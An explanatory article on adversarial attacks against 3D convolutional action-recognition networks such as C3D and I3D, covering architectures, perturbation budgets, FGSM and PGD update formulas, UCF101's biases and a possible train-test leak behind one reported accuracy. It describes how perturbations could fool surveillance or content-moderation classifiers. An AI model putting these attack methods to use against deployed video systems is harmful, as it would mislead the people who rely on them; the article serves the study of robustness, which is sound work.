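# Adversarial attacks on 3D convolutional action-recognition networks, tested on UCF101

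## What does it mean to attack a 3D convolutional action classifier?

An action classifier takes a short video and outputs a label for what the people in it are doing, such as bowling or playing the cello. Many of these classifiers are 3D convolutional networks, neural networks whose filters slide over time as well as over the height and width of the picture. Attacking one means computing small changes to the pixels that make it output a wrong label, ideally changes too small for a person watching the video to notice. The effect was first found in still images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made an image network misclassify pictures by adding perturbations that people can hardly perceive, and found that the same perturbation could fool another network trained on different data. Much of the later work on video uses UCF101, a collection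 of 13,320 YouTube videos in 101 classes of human action that the University of Central Florida (UCF) released in 2012.

### The clip and the convolution

Videos vary in length, but a 3D convolutional action classifier accepts a fixed number of frames at a time, called a clip. A video usually yields several clips. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, write the size of a clip as c × l × h × w, for colour channels, frames, height and width. Their network C3D, a frequent target of attacks, accepts clips of 3 × 16 × 112 × 112, or 602,112 numbers, compared with 37,632 for a single colour picture at the same resolution. Each number is the brightness of one colour at one pixel in one frame, normally on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker can change any of them.

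A convolution computes each output value from a small neighbourhood of input values. For pictures, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Human Action Recognition*, write it as

$$v_{ij}^{xy}=\tanh\Big(b_{ij}+\sum_m\sum_{p=0}^{P_i-1}\sum_{q=0}^{Q_i-1}w_{ijm}^{pq}\,v_{(i-1)m}^{(x+p)(y+q)}\Big)$$

Here $v_{ij}^{xy}$ is the value at position (x, y) of the j-th feature map in layer i, a feature map being the output of one filter and itself a kind of picture. The sum over m runs through the feature maps of the layer below, $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the height and width of the filter, the w are its weights, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. (More recent networks mostly put a rectifier, max(0, ·), in place of tanh.) The 3D version has one more index and one more sum:

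$$v_{ij}^{xyz}=\tanh\Big(b_{ij}+\sum_m\sum_{p=0}^{P_i-1}\sum_{q=0}^{Q_i-1}\sum_{r=0}^{R_i-1}w_{ijm}^{pqr}\,v_{(i-1)m}^{(x+p)(y+q)(z+r)}\Big)$$

where z is the position in time and $R_i$ the number of frames that the filter spans.

The added sum lets the network detect motion. For example, a filter that covers one pixel and two frames, with weights −1 and +1 and no constant, outputs the change in brightness from one frame to the next. A 2D filter can also accept several frames if they are stacked like colour channels, but it outputs a single 2D image, so the time axis is lost after the first layer. A 3D filter's output keeps the time axis, so the next layer can filter along it again.

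### C3D, layer by layer

C3D has eight convolutional layers, five pooling layers, two fully connected layers and a softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities. Every convolution uses 3 × 3 × 3 filters, so each output combines three neighbouring frames. Pooling shrinks the array by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The sizes in the table follow from the dimensions of the filters and pooling blocks.

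| Layer | Feature maps | Frames × height × width after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| input | 3 (colours) | 16 × 112 × 112 |
| conv1a | 64 | 16 × 112 × 112 |
| pool1 (1 × 2 × 2) | 64 | 16 × 56 × 56 |
| conv2a | 128 | 16 × 56 × 56 |
| pool2 (2 × 2 × 2) | 128 | 8 × 28 × 28 |
| conv3a, conv3b | 256 | 8 × 28 × 28 |
| pool3 (2 × 2 × 2) | 256 | 4 × 14 × 14 |
| conv4a, conv4b | 512 | 4 × 14 × 14 |
| pool4 (2 × 2 × 2) | 512 | 2 × 7 × 7 |
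| conv5a, conv5b | 512 | 2 × 7 × 7 |
| pool5 (2 × 2 × 2) | 512 | 1 × 3 × 3 or 1 × 4 × 4, depending on rounding |
| fc6, fc7 | 4,096 values each | none |
| softmax | one probability per class | none |

Tran and colleagues state a pooling stride of 1, which cannot be right because they also say the pooling makes the signal eight times smaller, which requires a stride of 2 in all three directions. The first pooling layer does not pool over time because they did not want to merge frames too early. They chose filters three frames deep after training smaller networks on UCF101 with depths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Depth 3 gave the highest accuracy, and depth 1, which amounts to filtering each frame separately, gave clearly the lowest.

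The number of input frames that a value depends on grows with depth, from three after conv1a to five after conv2a and as many as fourteen after conv3b. From conv4b onwards, every value can depend on all sixteen input frames, so an attacker who alters a single frame can in principle disturb all of these later layers.

### How the other architectures differ

*Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017) introduced I3D, a 3D network made by "inflating" an image classifier. Carreira and Zisserman took Inception-v1, pretrained on the ImageNet image dataset, copied the weights of each N × N filter N times along the time axis, and divided them by N. On a video that repeats one image, the N copies add up to the original filter's response, so I3D starts with what the image network had learned. It trains on clips of 64 frames (2.56 seconds) at 224 × 224 pixels, while C3D uses 16 frames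 (0.64 seconds). The full version adds a second network of the same design for optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between frames.

The 3D ResNet differs from C3D mainly in its depth. Hara, Kataoka and Satoh (2017), in *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?*, kept C3D's input size but trained networks of 18 to 200 layers. Shortcut connections make it practical to train networks this deep by adding each block's input to its output, which lets gradients bypass the block. Even the 18-layer version overfitted badly when trained on UCF101 alone, and for their UCF101 results they trained first on Kinetics, which has more than 300,000 videos.

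R(2+1)D splits every 3D convolution into a 2D convolution over height and width, followed by a rectifier and a 1D convolution over time. In *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017) chose the number of intermediate filters to keep the parameter count about the same. For a 3 × 3 × 3 filter with 64 feature maps on either side, the unsplit layer has 27 × 64 × 64 = 110,592 weights, and the split one has exactly as many with 144 intermediate filters. The split adds a nonlinearity, and it lowered training error in their experiments.

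*SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with two pathways that process the same stretch of video. In the paper's example, the slow pathway takes every sixteenth of 64 frames, four in all, and captures mainly objects and scenes. The fast pathway takes every second frame, 32 in all, and has an eighth as many channels. Lateral connections feed its motion features into the slow pathway. Because of this sampling, at least 28 of the 64 frames never enter the network, so an attacker who alters only those frames cannot change the label of that clip.

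Two older designs handle time outside the filters. A CNN+LSTM applies an image network to each frame and passes the features to an LSTM, a recurrent layer that updates an internal state from frame to frame. Because the LSTM receives only these condensed features, Carreira and Zisserman suspect that fine, low-level motion gets lost. A two-stream network applies one image network to a single colour frame and another to a stack of ten optical-flow frames, then averages their predictions. An external algorithm computes the flow, so changing the pixels affects the motion stream only if it changes the flow estimate.

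### Perturbations and budgets

Write x for a clip, F(x) for the network's output and δ for the perturbation. An adversarial example is an altered clip x + δ that the network labels wrongly although δ is small and the network labelled x correctly. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks in computer vision, put the attacker's task as an optimisation:

$$\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(F(x),\,F(x+\delta)\big)$$

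D measures how far the output has moved, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation that the rules of the experiment permit.

Researchers currently use four norms to measure the size of a perturbation δ. The l0 norm counts how many values change, l1 adds up the absolute changes, l2 is the Euclidean length of δ, and l-infinity is the largest change to any single value. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which evaluates the robustness of image classifiers, gives a separate ranking for each norm. Video papers usually set a limit on the l-infinity norm. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on video classifiers, uses a limit of 8/255 for white-box attacks, so no value may change by more than eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

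A claim of robustness applies only to the norm and perturbation budget it specifies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a defence claimed to withstand l2 perturbations up to 1.5. Defeating it with an l-infinity perturbation below 0.1 would be informative but would not refute that claim.

Clip length complicates the comparison with images. If all n values of an input change by the full ε, the perturbation has an l2 norm of ε√n. With ε = 8/255, that is about 6.1 for one 112 × 112 colour frame and about 24.3 for sixteen frames. The same l-infinity budget therefore allows an l2 perturbation four times as large in a sixteen-frame clip as in a single image, and a researcher who reuses an l2 budget from image work sets a stricter limit per pixel.

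### What the attacker knows and wants

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and papers on video mostly vary the knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the error for each of C3D's 602,112 input values. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in such directions and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each step. A black-box attacker has at most the network's outputs. They can submit altered clips, called queries, and read the results, or they can attack a surrogate, a network whose parameters they have, and hope that the perturbation transfers to the target. Guo and colleagues add a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as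 the architecture but not the weights.

An untargeted attack on UCF101 succeeds if the network gives any of the 100 wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs one in particular. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) try to make the network mislabel one chosen class of action while still labelling all the others correctly. They do this for stealth, since operators would notice if every activity in a surveillance stream were suddenly labelled as something rare.

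### How to count success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test videos that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test videos that it still labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked videos on which the attack works. Plinskiy and colleagues, like most others, count it only over videos that the network labelled correctly before the attack, since attacking a video that the network already gets wrong gains nothing.

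If success means any wrong label, the three figures are tied together:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For R(2+1)D on a sample of the 400-class Kinetics dataset (Kinetics-400), VCR-Bench reports a clean accuracy of 46.96% and an average attack success rate of 76.92%. Multiplying the clean accuracy by the share of attacks that fail, 23.08%, gives 10.84%, which is the robust accuracy it lists. (The benchmark describes these attacks as targeted, but the arithmetic fits counting any wrong label as a success.) A reader can't tell from the success rate alone how accurate the network was before the attacks.

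An attack's success also depends on whether it is judged by clip or by video. Hara and colleagues label a video by cutting it into non-overlapping 16-frame clips and averaging the class scores, so an attack can change the label of one clip without changing the label of the video.

### Who could alter the video

Li and colleagues are more explicit than most about how an attacker would gain access to the frames. They consider live systems, such as surveillance cameras or fall detection in homes for the elderly. The attacker either intercepts the stream on its way to the classifier and adds the perturbation there, as a man in the middle, or installs malware that alters the frames before classification. In both cases they assume the attacker also has access to the network and its training data, which is a strong assumption for someone who has only intercepted a video feed. The attacker still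 cannot know in advance what the camera will record.

Someone who uploads a video to get past content moderation, a case that Plinskiy and colleagues mention, is better placed because they have the finished file and as much time as the computation needs. An attacker who can only change the scene in front of the camera, for example with a printed patch, is worst placed because the perturbation has to survive being recorded by the camera under changing lighting and viewing angles.

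Most papers assume without discussion that the attacker has direct access to the digital frames, often in the exact form the network receives. C3D receives a 112 × 112 crop of frames that the system has already shrunk, which for UCF101 means from 240 × 320 to 128 × 171 pixels. A man-in-the-middle attacker alters the stream before this resizing, which would blur and shift the perturbation. A perturbation computed on the final crop therefore suits malware inside the system much better than interception of the video on its way there.

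## What does UCF101 contain, and what do classifiers learn from it?

The 13,320 videos in UCF101 are short. According to UCF, they last 7.21 seconds on average, the shortest 1.06 seconds and the longest 71.04, and all of them run at 25 frames per second with 320 × 240 pixels. An average video therefore has about 180 frames, enough for eleven C3D clips laid end to end, and the shortest has enough for only one. (UCF calls each file a clip, so its "13,320 clips" are whole videos.)

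The classes fall into five types, and half of the classes are sports. The last column gives the accuracy of the method that UCF published with the dataset in 2012.

| Type | Classes | Example | Accuracy in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 50 | Pole Vault | 50.54% |
| Human-object interaction | 20 | Typing | 38.52% |
| Body motion only | 16 | Baby Crawling | 36.26% |
| Playing musical instruments | 10 | Playing Cello | 37.42% |
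| Human-human interaction | 5 | Head Massage | 44.14% |

That method, which used no neural network, found corner-like points in space and time, described the shape and movement around each with hand-designed features, and counted how often each of 4,000 typical patterns occurred in a video. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then chose the label from the counts. UCF says the sports classes scored highest because their motions are distinctive and their backgrounds less cluttered.

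Each class has 25 groups of four to seven videos. UCF explains on the dataset's website that the videos in a group come from a single long video, so they often share a background or a viewpoint. The file names give the group and video numbers, so v_ApplyEyeMakeup_g03_c04.avi is the fourth video of the third group. An average class has 132 videos from only 25 sources, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests.

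### Splits, groups and an accuracy of 96.1%

UCF at first recommended 25 rounds of testing, each training on 24 of the groups in every class and testing on the remaining one. It now asks researchers on its website to use three official splits, which are fixed divisions into training and test videos. Split 1 has 9,537 training videos and 3,783 test videos. The test videos make up 28% of the data, or roughly seven of the 25 groups, and average about 37 per class, few enough for sampling error to matter.

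The website also warns researchers never to divide a group between training and test, because this would produce high accuracy. A network could label a test video correctly by matching the kitchen or the person to a training video, without learning anything general about the action. If videos are divided at random, each with a one-in-four chance of landing in the test set, a test video from a group of four has no groupmates in the training set only when the other three also land in the test set. The probability of that is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. For a group of seven, it is 1 in 4,096. At least 98% of the test videos would therefore share a group with a training video.

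This may bear on a well-known attack by Li and colleagues, who used C3D as a stand-in for a surveillance system and reported that it labelled 96.1% of unaltered UCF101 clips correctly. Tran and colleagues reported only 85.2% for C3D, even though they labelled whole videos, which is normally easier because averaging over clips cancels some errors. On Sports-1M, a much larger dataset of sports videos, one version of C3D correctly labelled 46.1% of clips and 61.1% of videos.

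*What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) offers a closer comparison. They trained C3D on split 1 after pretraining on Sports-1M, checked that its video accuracy matched the published figure, and measured a clip accuracy of 79%. The network that Li and colleagues attacked had less than a fifth of that 21% error rate.

Group leakage is one possible cause. Li and colleagues downloaded their trained network from a GitHub project. Another GitHub user, hehewang625327, reuses that project's script for listing the videos in *C3D-Tensorflow-slim* and describes it as putting three quarters of UCF101 into training and one quarter into testing, without mentioning the official splits. If the downloaded network was trained on a random division of this kind, its training set would have included about three quarters of the test videos in split 1, along with videos from the same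 groups as nearly all the rest.

Nobody has established that this happened. Li and colleagues say they used split 1 for both training and testing, but it is unclear whether that applies to the network they downloaded. hehewang625327 reached only 72% with the three-to-one division, so the division alone does not produce 96%. Still, 96.1%, the baseline for Li and colleagues' attack on UCF101, is a doubtful estimate of how well C3D labels unfamiliar videos.

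### Pretraining and clean accuracy

UCF101 is too small to train a large 3D network from random weights. Tran and colleagues trained smaller networks this way to choose a filter depth, each with about 17.5 million parameters, and clip accuracy on split 1 stayed below 50%. C3D itself has between 64 and 78 million weights, depending on how its last pooling layer rounds. That is large enough to memorise the training videos of split 1, which come from only about 1,800 groups.

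Researchers therefore pretrain the network on a larger dataset and reuse its filters. Tran and colleagues used Sports-1M, which has 1.1 million videos in 487 categories, about a hundred times as many videos as UCF101. For their UCF101 result, they kept the filters fixed. They ran each video through C3D in overlapping clips, averaged each of the 4,096 outputs of layer fc6 over the clips, and trained only a linear classifier on those averages. Even when they reduced the averages to ten numbers per video, accuracy was 52.8%, higher than that of the 2012 method. Huang and colleagues instead continued to train the whole network on UCF101. Kinetics later largely replaced Sports-1M for pretraining, and both I3D and the 3D ResNets used it.

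Clean accuracy rose quickly. The 2012 method scored 43.9% on the three official splits and 44.5% in the 25-round test. By 2015, the best earlier method using only colour frames scored 75.8%, and C3D raised this to 85.2%. Among methods that could also use optical flow and hand-designed features, C3D raised the best result from 89.1% to 90.4%. In 2017, Carreira and Zisserman reported about 98% for I3D with its optical-flow network and pretraining on Kinetics, which left later networks at most about two points to gain. *Video Understanding by Design* (2025), a survey of how datasets have shaped video models, follows the field from 3D convolutions to transformers and video foundation models. Accuracy on UCF101 is now too close to 100% to distinguish the best of these models.

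### How much does C3D lose without motion?

High accuracy on videos does not show that a network uses movement. The simplest way to check is to repeat one frame of a clip sixteen times and classify the result. When Huang and colleagues did this on UCF101, clip accuracy fell from 79% to 54%.

They argue that the 25-point drop exaggerates the importance of motion. C3D was not trained on frozen clips, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing motion. The chosen frame may also be a poor one, such as one that misses the object that identifies the action. They addressed these problems separately.

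For the first, they trained a second network, the temporal generator, to turn a single frame into a sixteen-frame clip. It learned to reproduce the values that the real clip causes in C3D's layers, without class labels. At test time the generator gets only one frame, so any movement in its output is a guess. With these generated clips, C3D came within 9 points of its normal accuracy.

For the second, they generated a clip from each of several candidate frames and kept the clip that C3D classified with the highest probability. This rule doesn't use the order of the frames or the true label. It narrowed the gap to 6 points. On Kinetics, where accuracy on normal clips was 47%, the same procedure reduced the gap from 15 points to 5.

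The real motion in a clip adds at most those 6 points to this network's accuracy. For about 40% of UCF101's classes, accuracy without real motion was no more than one point below normal. Walking With Dog depended on motion least, presumably because a dog on a lead is visible in any frame. Push Ups depended on it most, even though the generator had already raised its accuracy by 25 points. Overall accuracy was roughly normal with four of the sixteen frames, chosen and filled in the same way.

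Huang and colleagues showed that the real movement in a video adds little to what a network can already predict from one frame. This does not mean that C3D ignores change over time. The generator learned from UCF101's training videos, so given a still of a person holding a skipping rope, it can produce the kind of movement that usually follows, and C3D may well respond to that movement.

They also tested a selector that uses the true label to pick any frame from which C3D gets the right answer. With generated clips, this gave higher accuracy than C3D achieved on the original videos. They could see no visual feature that distinguished the frames that led to right answers from those that led to wrong ones, and they mention adversarial examples as a possible explanation. If that is right, ordinary differences between neighbouring frames are sometimes enough to change C3D's prediction, even without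 an attacker.

### Objects, scenes and people

A different approach is to leave out video networks altogether and ask how well an image network can do. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, define the bias of a dataset D towards a representation φ (a way of describing the input, such as by the objects in it) as

$$B(D,\varphi)=\log\frac{M(D,\varphi)}{M_{rnd}}$$

where M(D, φ) is the best accuracy that φ allows on D and M_rnd is the accuracy of guessing at random. A bias of zero means that the representation is no better than guessing.

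They took three copies of the image network ResNet-50, one trained on object classes, one on scene types and one on attributes of people. Without training these networks further, they computed features for single frames and fitted a linear classifier to predict the action. For each test video, they averaged the scores of 25 frames. The average is the same whatever order the frames are in, so the classifier cannot use motion information.

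The table lists their scores for four datasets, with the accuracies that follow if the logarithm is natural. (The base is not stated, but random sets of three UCF101 classes scored 1.08 for objects, just under ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which is the highest score possible with three classes.)

| Dataset | Classes | Objects | Scenes | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 (75%) | 4.09 (59%) | 4.23 (68%) |
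| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 (46%) | 2.92 (36%) | 2.98 (39%) |
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 (23%) | 3.96 (13%) | 4.31 (19%) |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 (9%) | 1.26 (7%) | 1.44 (9%) |

By these scores, UCF101 has the strongest scene bias of the eight datasets compared, and Kinetics has the strongest object bias. But the score compares accuracy with chance, so its maximum grows with the number of classes, from 4.62 for UCF101 to 5.99 for Kinetics. The two datasets differ much more in plain accuracy than in score. A linear classifier using object-recognition features correctly labels about three quarters of UCF101's test videos and less than a quarter of those in Kinetics.

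A classifier can recognise some UCF101 classes from objects or scenery alone. Playing Piano is the only class with pianos in it, so detecting a piano is enough to identify it. Basketball Dunk and Soccer Juggling involve quite different movements, but a classifier can tell them apart by the court and the field.

Li, Li and Vasconcelos built Diving48 to remove such clues. Its 18,404 videos show 48 kinds of competitive dive, all with similar pools, boards and swimwear, and some classes differ only in the number of somersaults. The Temporal Segment Network, which applies an image network to a few frames spread across the video, reaches 85.1% on UCF101 from three colour frames, about the same as C3D, but its colour-frame version reaches 16.77% on Diving48. C3D's accuracy on Diving48 rises with clip length, from 11.51% with eight frames to 27.60% with 64.

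*Only Time Can Tell* (2019) argues that the gains from optical flow on standard datasets depend more on which classes the datasets contain than on any general importance of motion. It identifies the classes that depend on temporal information by having people judge videos with shuffled frames, and reports that video models rank differently on those classes than on the full datasets. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2023) introduces two tests that use altered videos. The first keeps the person performing the action and replaces the background with unrelated images. The second repeats a single frame of such a video, which also removes the motion. A network that still names the action in the second test must be relying on the static foreground, such as a swimsuit or a guitar.

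### What an attacker can exploit

When one frame contains most of the evidence for a label, an attack can change the classifier's prediction by altering what the frames seem to contain, without disturbing the movement. The perturbations that Li and colleagues computed for UCF101 fit this account. They looked much alike from frame to frame, and a single image added to every frame worked about as well. The perturbations changed more over time on Jester, a dataset of 27 hand gestures in which sliding a hand left and sliding it right are different classes. Li and colleagues conjecture that appearance dominates in UCF101, so C3D can classify its videos with little temporal information.

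Their explanation is plausible, but the motion experiments do not prove it, because they measure which natural clues C3D needs for a correct label, and an attacker can add patterns that no camera would record. The 25-point drop on frozen clips shows that C3D's output depends on how frames change. A flickering perturbation could exploit that dependence even in a class like Walking With Dog, where the real motion hardly matters. A high attack success rate on UCF101 could therefore come from disrupting either appearance or motion. Distinguishing the two requires examining the perturbation, for example by shuffling its frames and measuring how much of its effect remains, or using a dataset such as Diving48, where the appearance of a single frame reveals little about the class.

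## How does attacking a clip differ from attacking an image?

The formulas for attacking an image also work on a clip. They require the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value. The loss is the error measure that training reduces and an attacker tries to increase. In a 3D network, though, the gradient for one frame also depends on the other frames. A clip also usually has many more values than an image, and people watch it in motion.

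### One step or many

Let x be a clip, y its correct label and L(F(x), y) the loss. The gradient g contains one number for each input value: the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx\sum_{t,h,w,c}g_{thwc}\,\delta_{thwc}$$

where t is the frame, h and w the position in the picture and c the colour. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker choose each δ freely between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when every value changes by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this reasoning to attack image networks and called the result the fast gradient sign method. For a clip with values from 0 to 255, it is

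$$x_{adv}=\Pi_{[0,255]}\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xL(F(x),y))\big)$$

where Π moves any value outside the valid range back to the nearest end of it. The attack takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. For a simple linear classifier it finds the worst perturbation that the budget permits, but in a deep network the gradient changes as the clip changes, so the result is only an approximation. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the image network GoogLeNet gave to a picture by altering its values by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

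PGD recomputes the gradient after every step. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, write the update for a clip as

$$\delta_{i+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(F(x+\delta_i),y))\big)$$

Here i counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π resets anything above ε to ε and anything below −ε to −ε. Suppose ε is 8 and α is 1.8. While the gradient for one value stays positive, that value's perturbation grows from 0 to 1.8, 3.6, 5.4 and 7.2. The fifth step would take it to 9, so Π resets it to 8. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers it to 6.2. A single step of size ε from δ = 0 is the fast gradient sign method. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

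The choice of norm affects how much each frame changes. Under an l-infinity budget, the first step alters every value with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so a frame that hardly affects the label changes as much as the most important one. Under an l2 budget, the best first-order perturbation is proportional to the gradient, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The frames with the largest gradients therefore change the most.

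### How far a change in one frame spreads

The gradient for one frame depends on the others because the network's layers combine frames. How quickly C3D does this follows from the sizes of its filters and pooling blocks. Let r be the number of input frames that a value in some layer can depend on, and j the distance, in input frames, between neighbouring values in that layer. A filter or pooling block that covers k positions in time and moves s positions at a time gives

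$$r_{new}=r+(k-1)\,j,\qquad j_{new}=s\,j$$

The input has r = j = 1. C3D's filters have k = 3 and s = 1, and its pooling layers after the first have k = s = 2. This matches the pooling in *Adaptive Feature Abstraction for Translating Video to Text* (2016), where value i after pooling depends on values 2i − 1 and 2i before it. The last two columns of the table show how many positions in time a change to frame 1 or frame 8 can affect.

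| Layer | Frames spanned (r) | Spacing (j) | Positions in time | Reached from frame 1 | Reached from frame 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 3 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| conv2a | 5 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| pool2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| conv3a | 10 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| conv3b | 14 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| pool3 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| conv4a | 24 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| conv4b | 32 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At the third pooling layer, each value has a span of 16 frames, the length of the clip. But each span extends past one end of the clip into padding, so no value depends on all 16 real frames. The layer's four positions cover frames 1–10, 1–14, 3–16 and 7–16. A change to frame 8 can affect all four positions at this layer, while a change to frame 1 can affect only the first two and reaches all four only after two more convolutions.

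These counts show which values can change, but not by how much. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each block, so a small change to another value may have no effect. The size of the change also depends on the filter weights. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) examined a version of I3D that takes 32 frames and whose first filters span five. The average size of the weights in those filters rose from 0.01 for the first of the five frames to 0.10 for the last. The first convolution and the pooling layer after it each have a stride of 2 in time, so the filters' strongest weights fall on every fourth frame. Those frames were much easier to attack than the ones between them. C3D has no stride in time before its second pooling layer, so its frames are probably more evenly vulnerable.

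### Attacking the frames jointly or one at a time

Someone who has only an image network f could attack each frame separately:

$$\delta_t=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t}L(f(x_t),y)\big)$$

If the attacker perturbs each frame separately, the perturbation for frame t depends only on frame t. In a joint attack, the attacker computes the gradient of L(F(x₁, …, x_T), y) through the 3D network, and this gradient can differ greatly between two frames that look the same.

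A 3D convolutional network can detect a change in brightness with a filter that has weights −1 and +1 on two successive frames. Brightening a pixel by ε in both frames leaves the filter's output unchanged, but darkening it by ε in the first and brightening it by ε in the second raises the output by 2ε. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so an image network would give them nearly the same perturbation, and the frame-by-frame attack would have almost no effect on this filter. The same attack could do as well as the joint attack on a filter with weights +1 and +1.

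The effectiveness lost by attacking each frame separately therefore depends on how strongly the 3D network responds to differences between frames. C3D gets most of its accuracy on UCF101 from appearance, so separate perturbations may work better there than on a dataset of hand gestures. This is a guess, since C3D may still be sensitive to artificial flicker.

PGD gives the joint attack a further advantage. After the first step, each frame's gradient depends on the changes already made to the other frames, so the perturbations can adapt to one another. An attacker who uses separate image losses perturbs each frame independently, however many steps the attack runs.

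Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, use frame-by-frame perturbations only as a first guess. They have no gradients from the video network, so they run the frames through a public image network trained on ImageNet and compute

$$\phi(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|b_n\circ f_l(x_n)-b_n\circ r_n\big\|_2^2\Big)$$

N is the number of frames, and f_l(x_n) are the features of frame n in layer l of the image network. The attacker tries to move these features towards r_n, the features of random noise in an untargeted attack or of a frame from the target class in a targeted one. The random mask b_n switches off some of the features, and ∘ is element-wise multiplication. Each term of the sum contains only one frame, so the perturbation for a frame doesn't depend on the other frames.

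Jiang and colleagues then divide the perturbation into patches, query the video network to estimate how each patch affects its loss, and weight the patches accordingly. If a patch lies within one frame, a negative weight reverses the perturbation only there, which is the correction the brightness example needs. The mask is partly meant to keep the attack from getting stuck where the frame-by-frame guess is too inaccurate for this correction to help.

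In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) give a rough measure of how well perturbations made against a frame-by-frame network work on a 3D one. They altered seven frames in 40-frame clips from UCF101 to fool Inception-v3, an image network. Of the altered clips, 37.80% also fooled I3D, a 3D network. But I3D has different weights from Inception-v3 as well as filters that cover time, so the missing temporal information does not necessarily explain every failure.

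### What more values give an attacker

The table compares two clips with a 224 × 224-pixel colour image, a common input size for image networks. The last column gives ε√n for a budget of 8/255.

| Input | Values | Relative to the image | Largest l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1 | 12.2 |
| C3D clip, 16 frames at 112 × 112 | 602,112 | 4 | 24.3 |
| I3D clip, 64 frames at 224 × 224 | 9,633,792 | 64 | 97.4 |

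Jiang and colleagues write that videos often have a hundred times as many dimensions as images. That is roughly true for I3D, but a C3D clip has only four times as many as a standard ImageNet picture because its frames are small.

A larger l2 norm does not mean that each pixel is noisier. The norm of the clip itself also grows with √n, so the ratio of noise to signal stays about the same. More values help the attacker because their effects on the loss add up. With the best first-order perturbation, δ = ε sign(g), the rise in the loss becomes

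$$\Delta L\approx\epsilon\sum|g_{thwc}|=\epsilon\|g\|_1$$

The changes to the input values all push the output in the same direction, so their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the total for a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If each input changes by at most ε, the output can change by εmn, so four times as many inputs would give four times the effect if m stayed the same.

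In practice, m does not stay the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks usually start training with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which makes a typical weight about 1/√n. The effect of the attack on a single neuron connected to all the inputs is then about

$$\epsilon\cdot n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=\epsilon\sqrt n$$

This comes to about 388ε for the image and 776ε for the C3D clip. Random noise of ±ε on every value would typically change the output by only about ε in both cases, because most of the effects cancel. The C3D clip has four times as many inputs as the image, so the attacker's advantage over random noise is twice as large. For the 64-frame I3D clip, it is eight times as large as for the image.

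Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for a wide class of untrained networks, including convolutional ones. In their experiments with images, it persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, though strong regularisation with a penalty on large gradients weakened and eventually removed it.

### What the first-order argument leaves out

The square-root rule applies when the input grows and the network's design otherwise stays the same. C3D and an ImageNet classifier also differ in layers, training data and classes, and any of these differences could affect vulnerability by more than a factor of two. The rule therefore doesn't show that C3D is twice as vulnerable as an image network.

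The extra values in a clip may give an attacker no advantage over attacking an image. Before any training on video, I3D's inflated filters respond to a clip that repeats one image 64 times as the original image network responds to that image, apart from effects at the two ends. If the attacker adds the same perturbation to all 64 frames, the clip still repeats one image, so the attacker changes 64 times as many values but gains only what the image attack would have gained. To gain more, the attacker has to vary the perturbation over time.

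The argument also concerns the loss, but an attack succeeds only if the label changes, which requires some wrong class to score higher than the correct one. If all sixteen frames contain good evidence for the correct class, its lead may be larger to begin with, and even a bigger rise in the loss may not be enough to change the label.

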